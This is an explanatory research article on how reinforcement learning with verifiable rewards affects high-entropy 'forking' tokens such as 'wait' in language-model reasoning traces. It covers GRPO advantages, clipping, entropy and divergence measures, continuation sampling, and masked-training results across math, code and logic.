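# Comparing the effects of reinforcement learning across math, code and logic at high-entropy forking tokens

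## What is being compared, and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks which attempts are correct, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. The method suits math, code and logic puzzles because a program can check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used it to raise one model's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

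DeepSeek-AI also published part of a trace, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, from partway through that training. The problem asked for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. The model squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and reached $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. Checking was justified because squaring an equation can add false solutions, and only one of this quartic's four real roots, $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$, solves the original equation.

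Suppose the same model writes "wait" in a math trace, in a programming trace just after writing a loop that runs one step too far, and in a Sudoku trace just after putting a second 7 in a row. The question is whether these three changes of direction depend on the same parts of the network, and whether RLVR strengthened those parts in all three domains or only in one.

### Tokens and next-token distributions

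A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each position, the network uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from the distribution and adds it to the text, and the network then computes the next distribution. A long trace contains thousands of these draws. DeepSeek-AI allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer early in training and 65,536 later.

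The next-token distribution varies a great deal from one position to the next. Halfway through the word "triangle", almost all the probability is on a single ending. After a finished step in an argument, "So" might have 60%, "Then" 20% and "Wait" 2%. Token entropy measures this spread, and is zero when one token has all the probability. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy was close to zero at about half the positions in math traces from Qwen3-8B. The high-entropy tokens included words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which the paper called forking tokens because the reasoning can go different ways from there. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), "wait" and "alternatively" typically signal that a model is reconsidering what it has already written. DeepSeek-AI saw the use of "wait" jump suddenly during training.

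### How RLVR changes the probabilities

Training starts from a base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. The most common method is based on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The current model writes a group of answers to each question, 64 in that work and 16 in DeepSeek-AI's later training. A checker then scores each answer. For math it compares the final result with the known one, and for code it compiles the program and runs it on test cases. Logic needs a separate checker for each kind of puzzle, and the training data for *MiniMax-M1* (2025) covered 41 kinds, including ciphers and Sudoku. In the simplest scheme, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

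What counts is how an answer did relative to the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ the number of answers, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With two right and two wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

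Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight, so a single right answer among 16 has an advantage of +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but the model then learns less from hard questions with a single success.

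The checker grades only the whole answer, so every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in a right answer and lowers the probability of every token in a wrong one. The probability of "wait" after a flawed step therefore rises only if answers that contain it there tend to score higher than the rest of their group. The same advantage can affect some tokens much more than others, because the push on a token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The push is nearly 1,000 times larger for a "wait" with a probability of 2% than for a token that completes a word and has a probability of 99.9%.

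Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability. Training often takes several steps on the same batch, and at each step the algorithm divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the batch. A token stops contributing once this ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$ in an answer with a positive advantage, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ in an answer with a negative one. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a "wait" that began at 2% drops out of a positive-advantage answer once it passes 2.4%, while a token that began at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. The upper limit therefore mainly affects rare words. In the early experiments for *MiniMax-M1*, "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" dropped out after the first step on each batch, and long reasoning failed to develop. Developers have loosened the limit in several ways. Wang and colleagues used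 a recipe called DAPO, which raises the upper limit to 1.28, and DeepSeek-AI set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first stage of training DeepSeek-R1. The MiniMax method, CISPO, caps the weight on a token's update but never discards the update; *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) kept a form of it. Two models can therefore differ at forking tokens because of their clipping rules, whatever domain they were trained on.

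### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers, and researchers who study their insides usually describe them by way of the residual stream. This is a long list of numbers that the network keeps for each position in the text. It begins as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it twice. In the notation of the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), slightly simplified,

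$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream between the layer's two additions. The network computes the next-token distribution from the stream after the last layer. Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can ask how much any one part contributed to the probability of "wait" at a given position. The answer is approximate, since the formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

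The first addition comes from attention heads, which carry information between positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight, combines information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. If a "wait" depends on a mistake forty tokens back, some head has to carry information about the mistake forward. The second addition comes from the MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each neuron in the block computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds its own fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that number. *Weight Patching* (2026) takes heads and single neurons as its basic units because each adds its own term to the stream. "Component" here means a head, a neuron or a whole MLP block, and a circuit is a set of connected components that together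 account for some behaviour.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a common subject of RLVR research, has 784 attention heads, 28 in each of its 28 layers. *CircuitLens* (2026) switched heads off and found 46 "reasoning-sensitive" ones, spread over 21 layers, whose removal hurt reasoning in particular. Neurons are harder to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A neuron that is active at a forking token in math and again at one in code may be doing a different job in each.

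### Three possible answers

An older experiment without reinforcement learning illustrates all the ways the comparison could come out. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model by present standards. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must supply "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a slightly different prompt, measured how much the answer shifted, and compared the 2% of heads that shifted it most in each task.

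**The same components do the same thing.** Of the 32 heads in the comparison, 25 were used in both tasks. Many of the heads that copied the name into the answer also copied the colour. If turns in reasoning work like this, an explanation found in math holds in code. For example, switching off a head that produces "wait" after a wrong equation should also suppress "wait" after a wrong loop. Sharing components would not guarantee correct answers, though. Within arithmetic, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models almost always failed on sums in words when they did not engage the circuit they used for sums in digits, and sometimes failed even when they did.

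**The same components are in different states.** In the names task, three "inhibition heads" steer the copying away from the wrong name. Merullo and colleagues found that these heads were also active in the colours task, but there they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one, and did not help. Forcing these three heads and one other to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. If math and code differed in this way, an explanation from math would identify the right components in code but be wrong about what they do there. A list of the heads active in both domains would miss this difference and make the domains look more alike than they are.

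**The components are different.** Merullo and colleagues also found essentially no overlap in GPT-2 Small between the names circuit and a published circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models. If math and code divide in this way, an explanation found in math won't carry over to code, and each domain needs its own investigation. In the worst case Merullo and colleagues describe, every task has its own circuit, and a complete collection of circuits is no easier to understand than the model itself.

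There is some reason to expect math, code and logic to share internal components. The models in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) were trained only on math but also improved at commonsense and science questions, and many of the same internal features appeared across the tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares neurons across 46 tasks and groups arithmetic, logic and code comprehension together as formal reasoning. This grouping is reasonable, but it does not establish which components are active at forking tokens.

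Finding out whether RLVR *strengthened* the shared components requires comparing the base model with the trained one. Earlier research reviewed in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests that further training often modifies a model's existing mechanisms rather than replacing them, so the mechanism behind "wait" may well predate RLVR. A head could serve all three domains in the base model and then gain influence only in math, perhaps because the training problems were all math. Math training could equally increase the head's influence in all three domains. Looking only at the trained model would not distinguish these cases.

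### Why compare at selected positions

Comparing domains by averaging each component's activity over whole traces would mostly measure routine tokens, such as word endings, brackets and numbers copied from the line above. The base model already handles these well, and RLVR changes little at these positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) found near-zero change at more than 83% of positions in one trained model and more than 98% in another.

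Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens and 20 real turning points. One attention head adds 1 unit to the score of the chosen token at each turning point and nothing elsewhere, so its average is 0.02. Another head helps to finish words and close brackets, and adds 0.1 at every position. Its average is five times as high, although it has no particular connection to the turning points. Ranking heads by their averages would mostly pick out those the network uses to write fluently. Math and logic traces might then look alike because both are largely English prose, and code might look different because of its indentation and semicolons. The comparison therefore uses measurements at selected positions, called sites, where the reasoning may turn and where training may have changed the probabilities.

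## How forking tokens are identified

Researchers usually find forking tokens by computing the entropy at every position in a trace and keeping the positions with the highest values. This requires only one model and one pass over the text. But entropy measures only uncertainty, and a model can be uncertain between two wordings of the same step. Other methods compare the base model with the RL-trained one, measure how widely attention heads attend, match words against a list, or sample new continuations to see where each choice leads.

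### Entropy and the top 20 percent

If $p_{t,v}$ is the probability that a model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, the token entropy is

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_{t,v}\log p_{t,v},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the base model has just finished a step and gives "So" a probability of 0.5, "But" 0.3 and "Wait" 0.2. The three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so the entropy is 1.03. Three tokens can reach at most 1.10, when each has a third of the probability.

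Wang and colleagues computed this entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while answering AIME questions from 2024 and 2025. Half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. The top 20% were above 0.672, which became the threshold for a forking token. A 60/40 choice between two tokens is just above this threshold, with an entropy of 0.673, while a 90/10 choice is well below it, at 0.325. Because the threshold is a percentile from one model on one competition, it has no special significance for other models or tasks. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 1.2, which requires at least four possible tokens.

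Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy over all occurrences of each token, left out rare tokens, and listed the 100 highest and 100 lowest averages. The high list included "wait" and "however", along with words that give a reason ("since", "because") or introduce an assumption or definition ("assume", "given", "define"). The low list had word endings, fragments of source code and pieces of mathematical expressions.

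These lists can mislead because entropy is a property of a position, not a word. The formula uses the whole distribution, regardless of which token is then drawn. In "not only the sum but also the product", the word "but" is nearly forced, so the entropy there is close to zero. At the example site above, the same word comes from a distribution with an entropy of 1.03. *HTPO* (2026) notes that "therefore", "since" and "but" also appear among low-entropy tokens, though in relatively small numbers. A record of forking tokens therefore has to give the trace and position as well as the word.

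Wang and colleagues also tested whether the high-entropy positions behave differently by varying the decoding temperature, the number that divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. They applied one temperature wherever entropy exceeded 0.672 and another everywhere else, and varied one while holding the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at those positions gave much better scores than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. So the model benefits from randomness at the uncertain positions as a group. But the test changed the temperature at about a fifth of all positions at once, so we can't tell from it how many of them are real decisions.

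A close relative of entropy uses only the most likely tokens. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, average the log-probabilities of the top $k$ tokens, with $k=10$, and branch where this confidence is lowest:

$$c_t=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{t,(j)}.$$

The printed formula needs a minus sign in front because it gives the opposite of what the method needs. Its value is lowest where one token dominates, since the other nine tokens then have tiny probabilities and very negative logarithms.

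### Comparing the base model with the trained one

Entropy can show where one model is uncertain, but finding where RLVR changed something takes both models, reading the same text. *Sparse but Critical* took traces written by the RL-trained model and computed both models' next-token distributions at every position. It measured the gap between them by Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. With $p_t$ for the base model's distribution and $q_t$ for the trained model's,

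$$\mathrm{JS}_t=\tfrac12\sum_v p_{t,v}\log\frac{p_{t,v}}{m_{t,v}}+\tfrac12\sum_v q_{t,v}\log\frac{q_{t,v}}{m_{t,v}},\qquad m_t=\tfrac12(p_t+q_t).$$

The divergence is 0 when the models agree exactly and $\log 2$, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. Swapping the models leaves it unchanged. It also stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token the other might write, which is useful because researchers often keep only the most likely tokens to save memory. The Qwen team counted a divergence above 0.1 as high.

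Signed log-probability difference adds a direction. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) defines it for a single token as

$$\Delta_t(v)=\log q_{t,v}-\log p_{t,v}.$$

A positive value means that the trained model favours the token more than the base model did. Suppose that training changes the example site as follows:

| Next token | Base model | RL-trained model | Signed difference |
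|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 |
| "But" | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.04 |
| "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |

The averaged distribution $m_t$ is 0.3, 0.575 and 0.125. The two sums are 0.154 and 0.177, so the JS divergence is about 0.165 and the site counts as changed. The signed differences show that training moved probability to "But" from both of the other words, including "Wait". Someone who tracked only "wait" would see a fall here and might conclude that the model had become less likely to reconsider.

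Each measure has a weakness. JS divergence picks out every kind of change, whether or not the reasoning changes direction there. In *Sparse but Critical* the average divergence was highest near the start of an answer and rose again near the end, which the Qwen team links to the formatting of the answer and the decision to stop. The signed difference is based on a ratio, so it can be large even for tokens the trained model almost never writes. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 scores +2.30, more than twice the score of "But". *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found that the tokens with the largest positive differences had low probabilities in both models. Even so, selecting by signed difference took fewer token replacements to reach the trained model's accuracy than selecting by divergence or entropy.

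Akgül and colleagues used a simpler test, checking whether the two models have the same first choice. In the example, the first choice changes from "So" to "But". Across four pairs of models on the MATH-500 problem set, training replaced the base model's first choice with another of its top five at 1.03% to 3.96% of positions. However, the test counts a shift in probabilities from 51/49 to 49/51 as a change and does not detect when the first choice's probability rises from 51% to 99%.

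The example also shows why the model used for selection has to be fixed beforehand. Entropy at this site falls from 1.03 under the base model to 0.52 under the trained one, so with a threshold of 0.672 the site is a fork only under the base model. Selecting with the trained model would drop sites where training lowered entropy below the threshold, and those may be the sites where it had the most effect. Selecting with the base model would miss sites where training raised entropy above the threshold. The two sets mostly overlapped in a Qwen3-14B model that Wang and colleagues trained, with 86.67% of the top-20% positions by entropy the same before and after training. The other 13% or so could still bias a comparison if they are mostly math sites where training had its largest effect.

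### Attention entropy and word lists

Attention entropy describes something quite different from uncertainty about the next token. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, took one layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, usually layer 20, and averaged the attention weights of all its heads. If $a_{t,j}$ is the average weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$, and $N_t$ is the number of positions it can read from, then

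$$A_t=-\frac{1}{\log N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t}a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}.$$

Attention entropy is 0 if the heads read from a single position and 1 if they read equally from all of them. Within each answer, Li and colleagues called the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy "anchors" and the 20% with the highest "explorers". Over 97,995 tokens, attention entropy had a correlation of only −0.19 with token entropy. The two measures can differ because a model may give similar probabilities to several next tokens while reading from two earlier premises, or write a predictable linking phrase while reading from a hundred positions. The distinction matters for training, since five of eight runs that trained only on explorers collapsed.

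Attention entropy, though, is a poor way to select sites for comparing components. If a researcher picks math and code sites because attention is widely spread at both, the attention heads there will look alike partly because of that choice.

Word lists need no access to the model at all. A position counts if its token is in a chosen set $W$:

$$o_t\in W,\qquad W=\{\text{“wait”},\ \text{“hmm”},\ \text{“but”},\ \ldots\}.$$

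Here $o_t$ is the token at position $t$. A list finds candidate moments of reconsideration quickly, even in traces from a closed model, but it also picks up the "but" in "not only … but also". *ARES* (2025) reduces this problem by counting a token only if it is both on its list and in the top 5% by entropy. The list contains tokens that a GPT model judged to signal a step in reasoning.

Filtering a word list cannot add words that the list omits. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, studied a task in which a model decides whether two numbers in company reports state the same fact. In one answer, the decisive choices were between "transferred" and "financial", "2024" and "2023", and "different" and "consistent". None of these words would be on a list of words that signal a change of mind.

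Paragraph breaks are another marker that is easy to find. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) examined failed AIME attempts by four reasoning models and found high entropy right after a break. Breaks made up only 2–3% of positions, but 18–35% of the highest-entropy 5% of positions were within two tokens of a break. The paper concludes that every paragraph boundary is a forking point. However, the evidence only shows uncertainty, which may arise because a model has several ways to begin a paragraph.

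### Sampling continuations

The most direct test is to change the token and let the model finish. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5. They started from one complete answer and went through it token by token. At each position they took every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations from each. Let $o_{t,w}$ be the distribution of final answers after the model writes $w$ at position $t$, and let $w^*$ be the token in the original answer. The alternative $w$ is a fork if

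$$d(o_{t,w},\,o_{t,w^*})>\varepsilon.$$

The distance $d$ was the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.6 in the main results. This is a strict standard, because if the original token leads to two answers equally often and the alternative leads to them in an 85/15 split, the distance is only 0.49.

Some forks were easy to understand. When asked about an American actress born on a certain date, the model could write "Robin", which led towards the correct Robin Tunney, or "Mia", after which it settled on the wrong Mia Sara. Others were surprising, as in one word problem where the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or "by", although the parenthesis only introduced a detail the solution did not need.

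Bigelow and colleagues also averaged the outcomes over the alternatives at each position and looked for sudden shifts along the answer. They found at least one shift in only 27% of answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A rule that marks the top 20% of tokens would mark forks in practically all of them. Answers looked less stable when alternatives were tested one at a time, because the average chance of completing a GSM8K answer without sampling a fork was only 0.18. Most of these forks are unlikely to be sampled at any one position, but the chance of sampling at least one grows over a whole answer.

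The method uses about a million tokens per answer, and its estimates are noisy when there are few samples. If two answers are equally likely, estimating each probability from 20 continuations gives a standard error of 11 percentage points, and using 200 reduces it to 3.5. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 1,000 continuations per position and found that most apparent jumps in the outcome distribution were noise. With more samples, the distribution became smooth except at a few sharp changes. Their statistical model pools neighbouring positions between those changes, which reduces the tokens needed to about an eighth with only a small increase in error. However, the method effectively missed the forks when the tested positions were 32 or more tokens apart.

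Pang and colleagues save more by using entropy first. For each answer they take the five positions with the highest entropy, try three alternative tokens at each, and sample ten continuations per alternative, or 150 in all. If $C_{j,1},\dots,C_{j,10}$ are the continuations from alternative $j$, the position is a fork when

$$\max_j\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{l=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}(C_{j,l})\neq\text{answer}(\text{original})\big]>0.5.$$

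This works for yes-or-no tasks that the model usually answers the same way, but it is less reliable for competition math. If a model reaches its original answer on only 30% of attempts, about 70% of continuations will reach a different answer whichever token they follow, including the original, so the test would count synonyms as forks. Bigelow and colleagues avoided this problem by also sampling continuations from the original token.

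A shortcut avoids new continuations altogether. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) masks one token in a finished trace and measures how far the model's distribution over the final answer moves:

$$I_t=\sum_z P(z\mid\text{trace})\log\frac{P(z\mid\text{trace})}{P(z\mid\text{trace without token }t)}.$$

Here $z$ runs over possible answer tokens. The score measures how much the answer depends on that token when everything after it stays in place. This can differ from how much the token affected what the model wrote next. If "But" led the model to a corrected equation, removing "But" leaves the equation in the text, so the score may be close to zero.

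### False positives and false negatives

Synonyms are the standard false positive. An even choice between "so" and "thus" has an entropy of 0.69 and passes the 0.672 threshold, although both words introduce the same conclusion. Pang and colleagues give the example of "company" and "company's". Such cases seem to be common. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labelled the tokens used to plan a solution and compared them with the top 30% of tokens by entropy. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. The rest were largely variations in phrasing or calculation.

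Papers disagree somewhat about connecting words. Wang and colleagues treat "however" and "thus" as typical forks. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives connectives as an example of high-entropy tokens that may carry little meaning, and it combines entropy with a separate score for whether a token is necessary. Settling this requires comparing continuations, because two tokens that seem interchangeable to a reader may not be interchangeable for the model. *Sparse but Critical* found that replacing the trained model's tokens with ones that looked equally reasonable could still make the solution go wrong, and the parenthesis in GPT-3.5's answer had a similar effect.

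Entropy thresholds produce false negatives when a model is confident in a wrong choice. Suppose a model writing a program gives 99% probability to a loop that stops one step early and 1% to the correct loop. The entropy is 0.056, far below any threshold in use, even though this choice determines whether the program passes. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) measured something similar in an agent that works with several kinds of media. At 20.8% of the steps identified as forks, entropy was no higher than the average for the whole run. Most of these cases came from short runs or easy questions.

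A 2026 proof explains how far entropy can be trusted here. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, consider how much the next token reveals, on average, about whether the answer will be right. If $r$ is the reward and $s_t$ is the text so far, this mutual information satisfies

$$I(o_t;r\mid s_t)\le H_t.$$

A token must therefore have high entropy to reveal much about the outcome, but a high-entropy token may reveal nothing about it, as with the choice between "so" and "thus".

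"On average" here means averaged over what the model itself tends to write. If the early-stopping loop always fails and the correct one always passes, the token fully determines the reward, but its information about the reward is still only 0.056 because the model almost always fails. So the proof doesn't rule out decisive choices at low-entropy positions, and RLVR can find them. In a group of 16 answers, the correct loop has about a one-in-seven chance of appearing at least once, and a single success among 16 gets a very large advantage. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Critical* that DAPO, with its looser clipping, changed both confident and uncertain predictions, while a more conservative recipe mostly changed uncertain ones.

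The best evidence for entropy comes from Akgül and colleagues. Positions where training changed the model's first-choice token had 7.6 to 12.6 times the base-model entropy of other positions. Letting the trained model choose the token wherever base-model entropy exceeded 1.2 recovered all of its accuracy advantage over the base model in one pair of models and much of it in the others. Entropy is therefore a good guide to where training made a difference in these models, all of which they tested on math. It is a weaker guide to which individual positions are decisions, because the replacements included many uncertain positions where the choice of token may not have mattered.

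High-entropy tokens also tend to cluster. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) shows a trace in which the four highest-entropy tokens all lie in one narrow stretch. Forcing the branch points apart helped, but choosing them by the entropy of whole sentences worked better. Neighbouring high-entropy tokens may belong to a single decision, so a study that counts each one separately could overstate its evidence.

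### Which criterion to use

The base model's entropy is the best starting point for choosing the sites at which to compare math, code and logic. It does not depend on what training changed, so the same sites can be used for several trained models. The researcher should fix the threshold or percentage in advance, along with the model that generates the traces, and take at most one site per sentence. Selecting sites by JS divergence instead would guarantee that training had changed every one, so the study could no longer measure how often training changes the model's predictions at a fork.

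JS divergence is the right measure for that later question, and the signed difference shows which token gained probability. A minimum probability, such as 1% in at least one model, keeps very rare tokens from dominating the signed differences. Word lists can help label sites after selection, for example to separate "but" from "so". Attention entropy can help check whether math and code sites differ only in how widely attention is spread.

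Showing that a site is a real decision requires sampling continuations, including some from the original token. Doing this for every site would take too much compute, so it should be done for a random sample of sites from each domain. The sample should include low-entropy positions, because otherwise there is no way to estimate how many confident mistakes the entropy threshold missed.

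## Testing whether reinforcement learning acts at these tokens

The claim that reinforcement learning acts at forking tokens can mean three things. First, a model may improve just as much when its updates come only from those tokens. Second, training may change next-token probabilities mainly at those positions. Third, the trained model's higher accuracy may depend on the tokens it chooses there.

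One of these claims can be true while another is false, because the network uses the same weights at every position in a text. An update that raises the probability of "But" after a finished step also alters weights that the network uses to close a bracket forty tokens later, so training on forks alone can change predictions elsewhere. A prediction can also change without affecting the answer, such as when a model starts to prefer "thus" to "so".

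### Training only on the high-entropy tokens

The best test of whether these tokens can drive learning comes from Wang and colleagues, who changed one term in DAPO's training objective. For each batch of answers, they computed token entropy under the model in training, found the threshold $\tau$ that separates the top 20% of tokens, and dropped the rest from the update:

$$J=\frac{1}{\sum_i|o_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathbf{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]\;\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big).$$

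Here $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $w_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio that clipping constrains. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for tokens with entropy at or above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Low-entropy tokens still affect whether an answer is right, but they no longer contribute to the weight updates.

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 math problems, once with this mask and once with ordinary DAPO. They averaged accuracy over six math benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each question:

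| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% only | Gain | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +4.1 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +3.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Training on a fifth of the tokens was enough in all three models, and in the larger two it was better than training on every token. In the 32B model, this advantage also held on a set of programming problems. The exact percentage mattered little. The 8B model did about equally well with the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens, while the larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%.

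Training the 8B model on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy instead gave much lower accuracy. About half of all tokens have almost no entropy, and a token whose probability is already near 1 receives almost no gradient. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found that low-probability tokens accounted for most of the total gradient in a DAPO step, although the model rarely samples them. The bottom-80% run therefore discarded most of the training signal. Its poor result shows that training on low-entropy tokens alone isn't enough, but not whether they help when high-entropy tokens are also included.

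Wang and colleagues suggest that training on fewer tokens beats training on all of them because the model explores more. Training on the top 20% of tokens kept the model's overall entropy higher than training on 10%, 50% or 100%, so the model kept trying different approaches for longer. Answers also grew longer, by an average of 24% to 61% depending on the model. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer and more varied attempts rather than better choices at the forks.

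The trained positions mostly stayed close to the base model's forks, even though the mask changes with the model. For the 14B model, the overlap with the base version was 98.7% at step 112, about 93% from step 160 to step 800, and near 87% from step 864 onwards, ending at 86.67%. The base model's entropy is therefore a fair guide to which tokens such a mask would have selected throughout training.

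The evidence from models outside the Qwen family is limited. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers written by Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning on the remaining 7,398 problems then worked better with the mask than without it, but both runs scored so low on AIME 2024 that they call the result less convincing. This Llama model may also have picked up Qwen's pattern of forks when it learned to imitate Qwen's reasoning.

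A second group, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), repeated the comparison in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*. They ran the top-20% method on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, starting from versions that Qwen had already trained to follow instructions. The method raised average math accuracy from 61.6% with GRPO to 65.0% in the 4B model, and from 63.3% to 65.3% in the 8B model. The 4B model's 3.4-point gain makes it harder to attribute the weak result in Wang and colleagues' 8B run to model size alone.

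The same experiments suggest that low-entropy tokens do contribute something. Liu and colleagues' method, Archer, trains on every token but restricts low-entropy tokens more tightly. High-entropy tokens get a clipping range of 0.5, while low-entropy tokens get a range of 0.2 and a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting probabilities. Archer reached 67.1% accuracy with the 4B model. When Liu and colleagues masked the low-entropy tokens and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell to 66.0%. This is the cleanest available test of how masking affects accuracy, but the difference is small and comes from one model on math.

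For code, the treatment of low-entropy tokens may matter more. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on programming problems, removing the KL penalty from those tokens reduced accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 29.4% to 26.6% and made the model more repetitive. Making the penalty five times as strong reduced accuracy to 26.2%. We can't tell from these runs how a full mask would perform on code. *EARL* (2025) applies such a mask to models that write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits, on the grounds that updates to predictable syntax are wasted.

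Other methods soften the cutoff. He and colleagues replace it with continuous weights, which strengthen updates at high-entropy forks and reduce them elsewhere. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) argues for keeping low-entropy tokens because the same word stems often appear in both high- and low-entropy tokens. *Sparse but Critical* tried weighting tokens by how far recent updates had moved their probabilities. Favoring the tokens that had moved most raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three competitions from 42.5% to 45.1%, but favoring those that had moved least raised it to 44.9%. If opposite weightings both help, a gain from reweighting tokens is weak evidence about which tokens matter.

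The first claim therefore holds in a limited form. High-entropy tokens are enough to drive learning on math in Qwen models, but other tokens may also help.

### Where the probabilities change

Finding where probabilities changed requires comparing the two finished models on the same text. The near-zero changes mentioned earlier were measured in two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, on their own AIME answers. They covered more than 83% of positions in the model trained with DAPO, and more than 98% in the one trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO. The pattern was similar in Qwen3-8B, in Mistral-Small-24B and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

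The changes look sparser than they are because the researchers computed JS divergence on truncated distributions. Both models sampled with a top-p of 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 70% of the probability at each position. Suppose training raises "So" from 75% to 98%. Both truncated distributions then contain only "So", and the divergence is zero, although it would be about 0.07 on the full distributions. The researchers repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions, and the changes were still sparse. A study that compares domains should nevertheless use full distributions, since truncation hides any change at a position where both models give the same token a probability of at least 70%.

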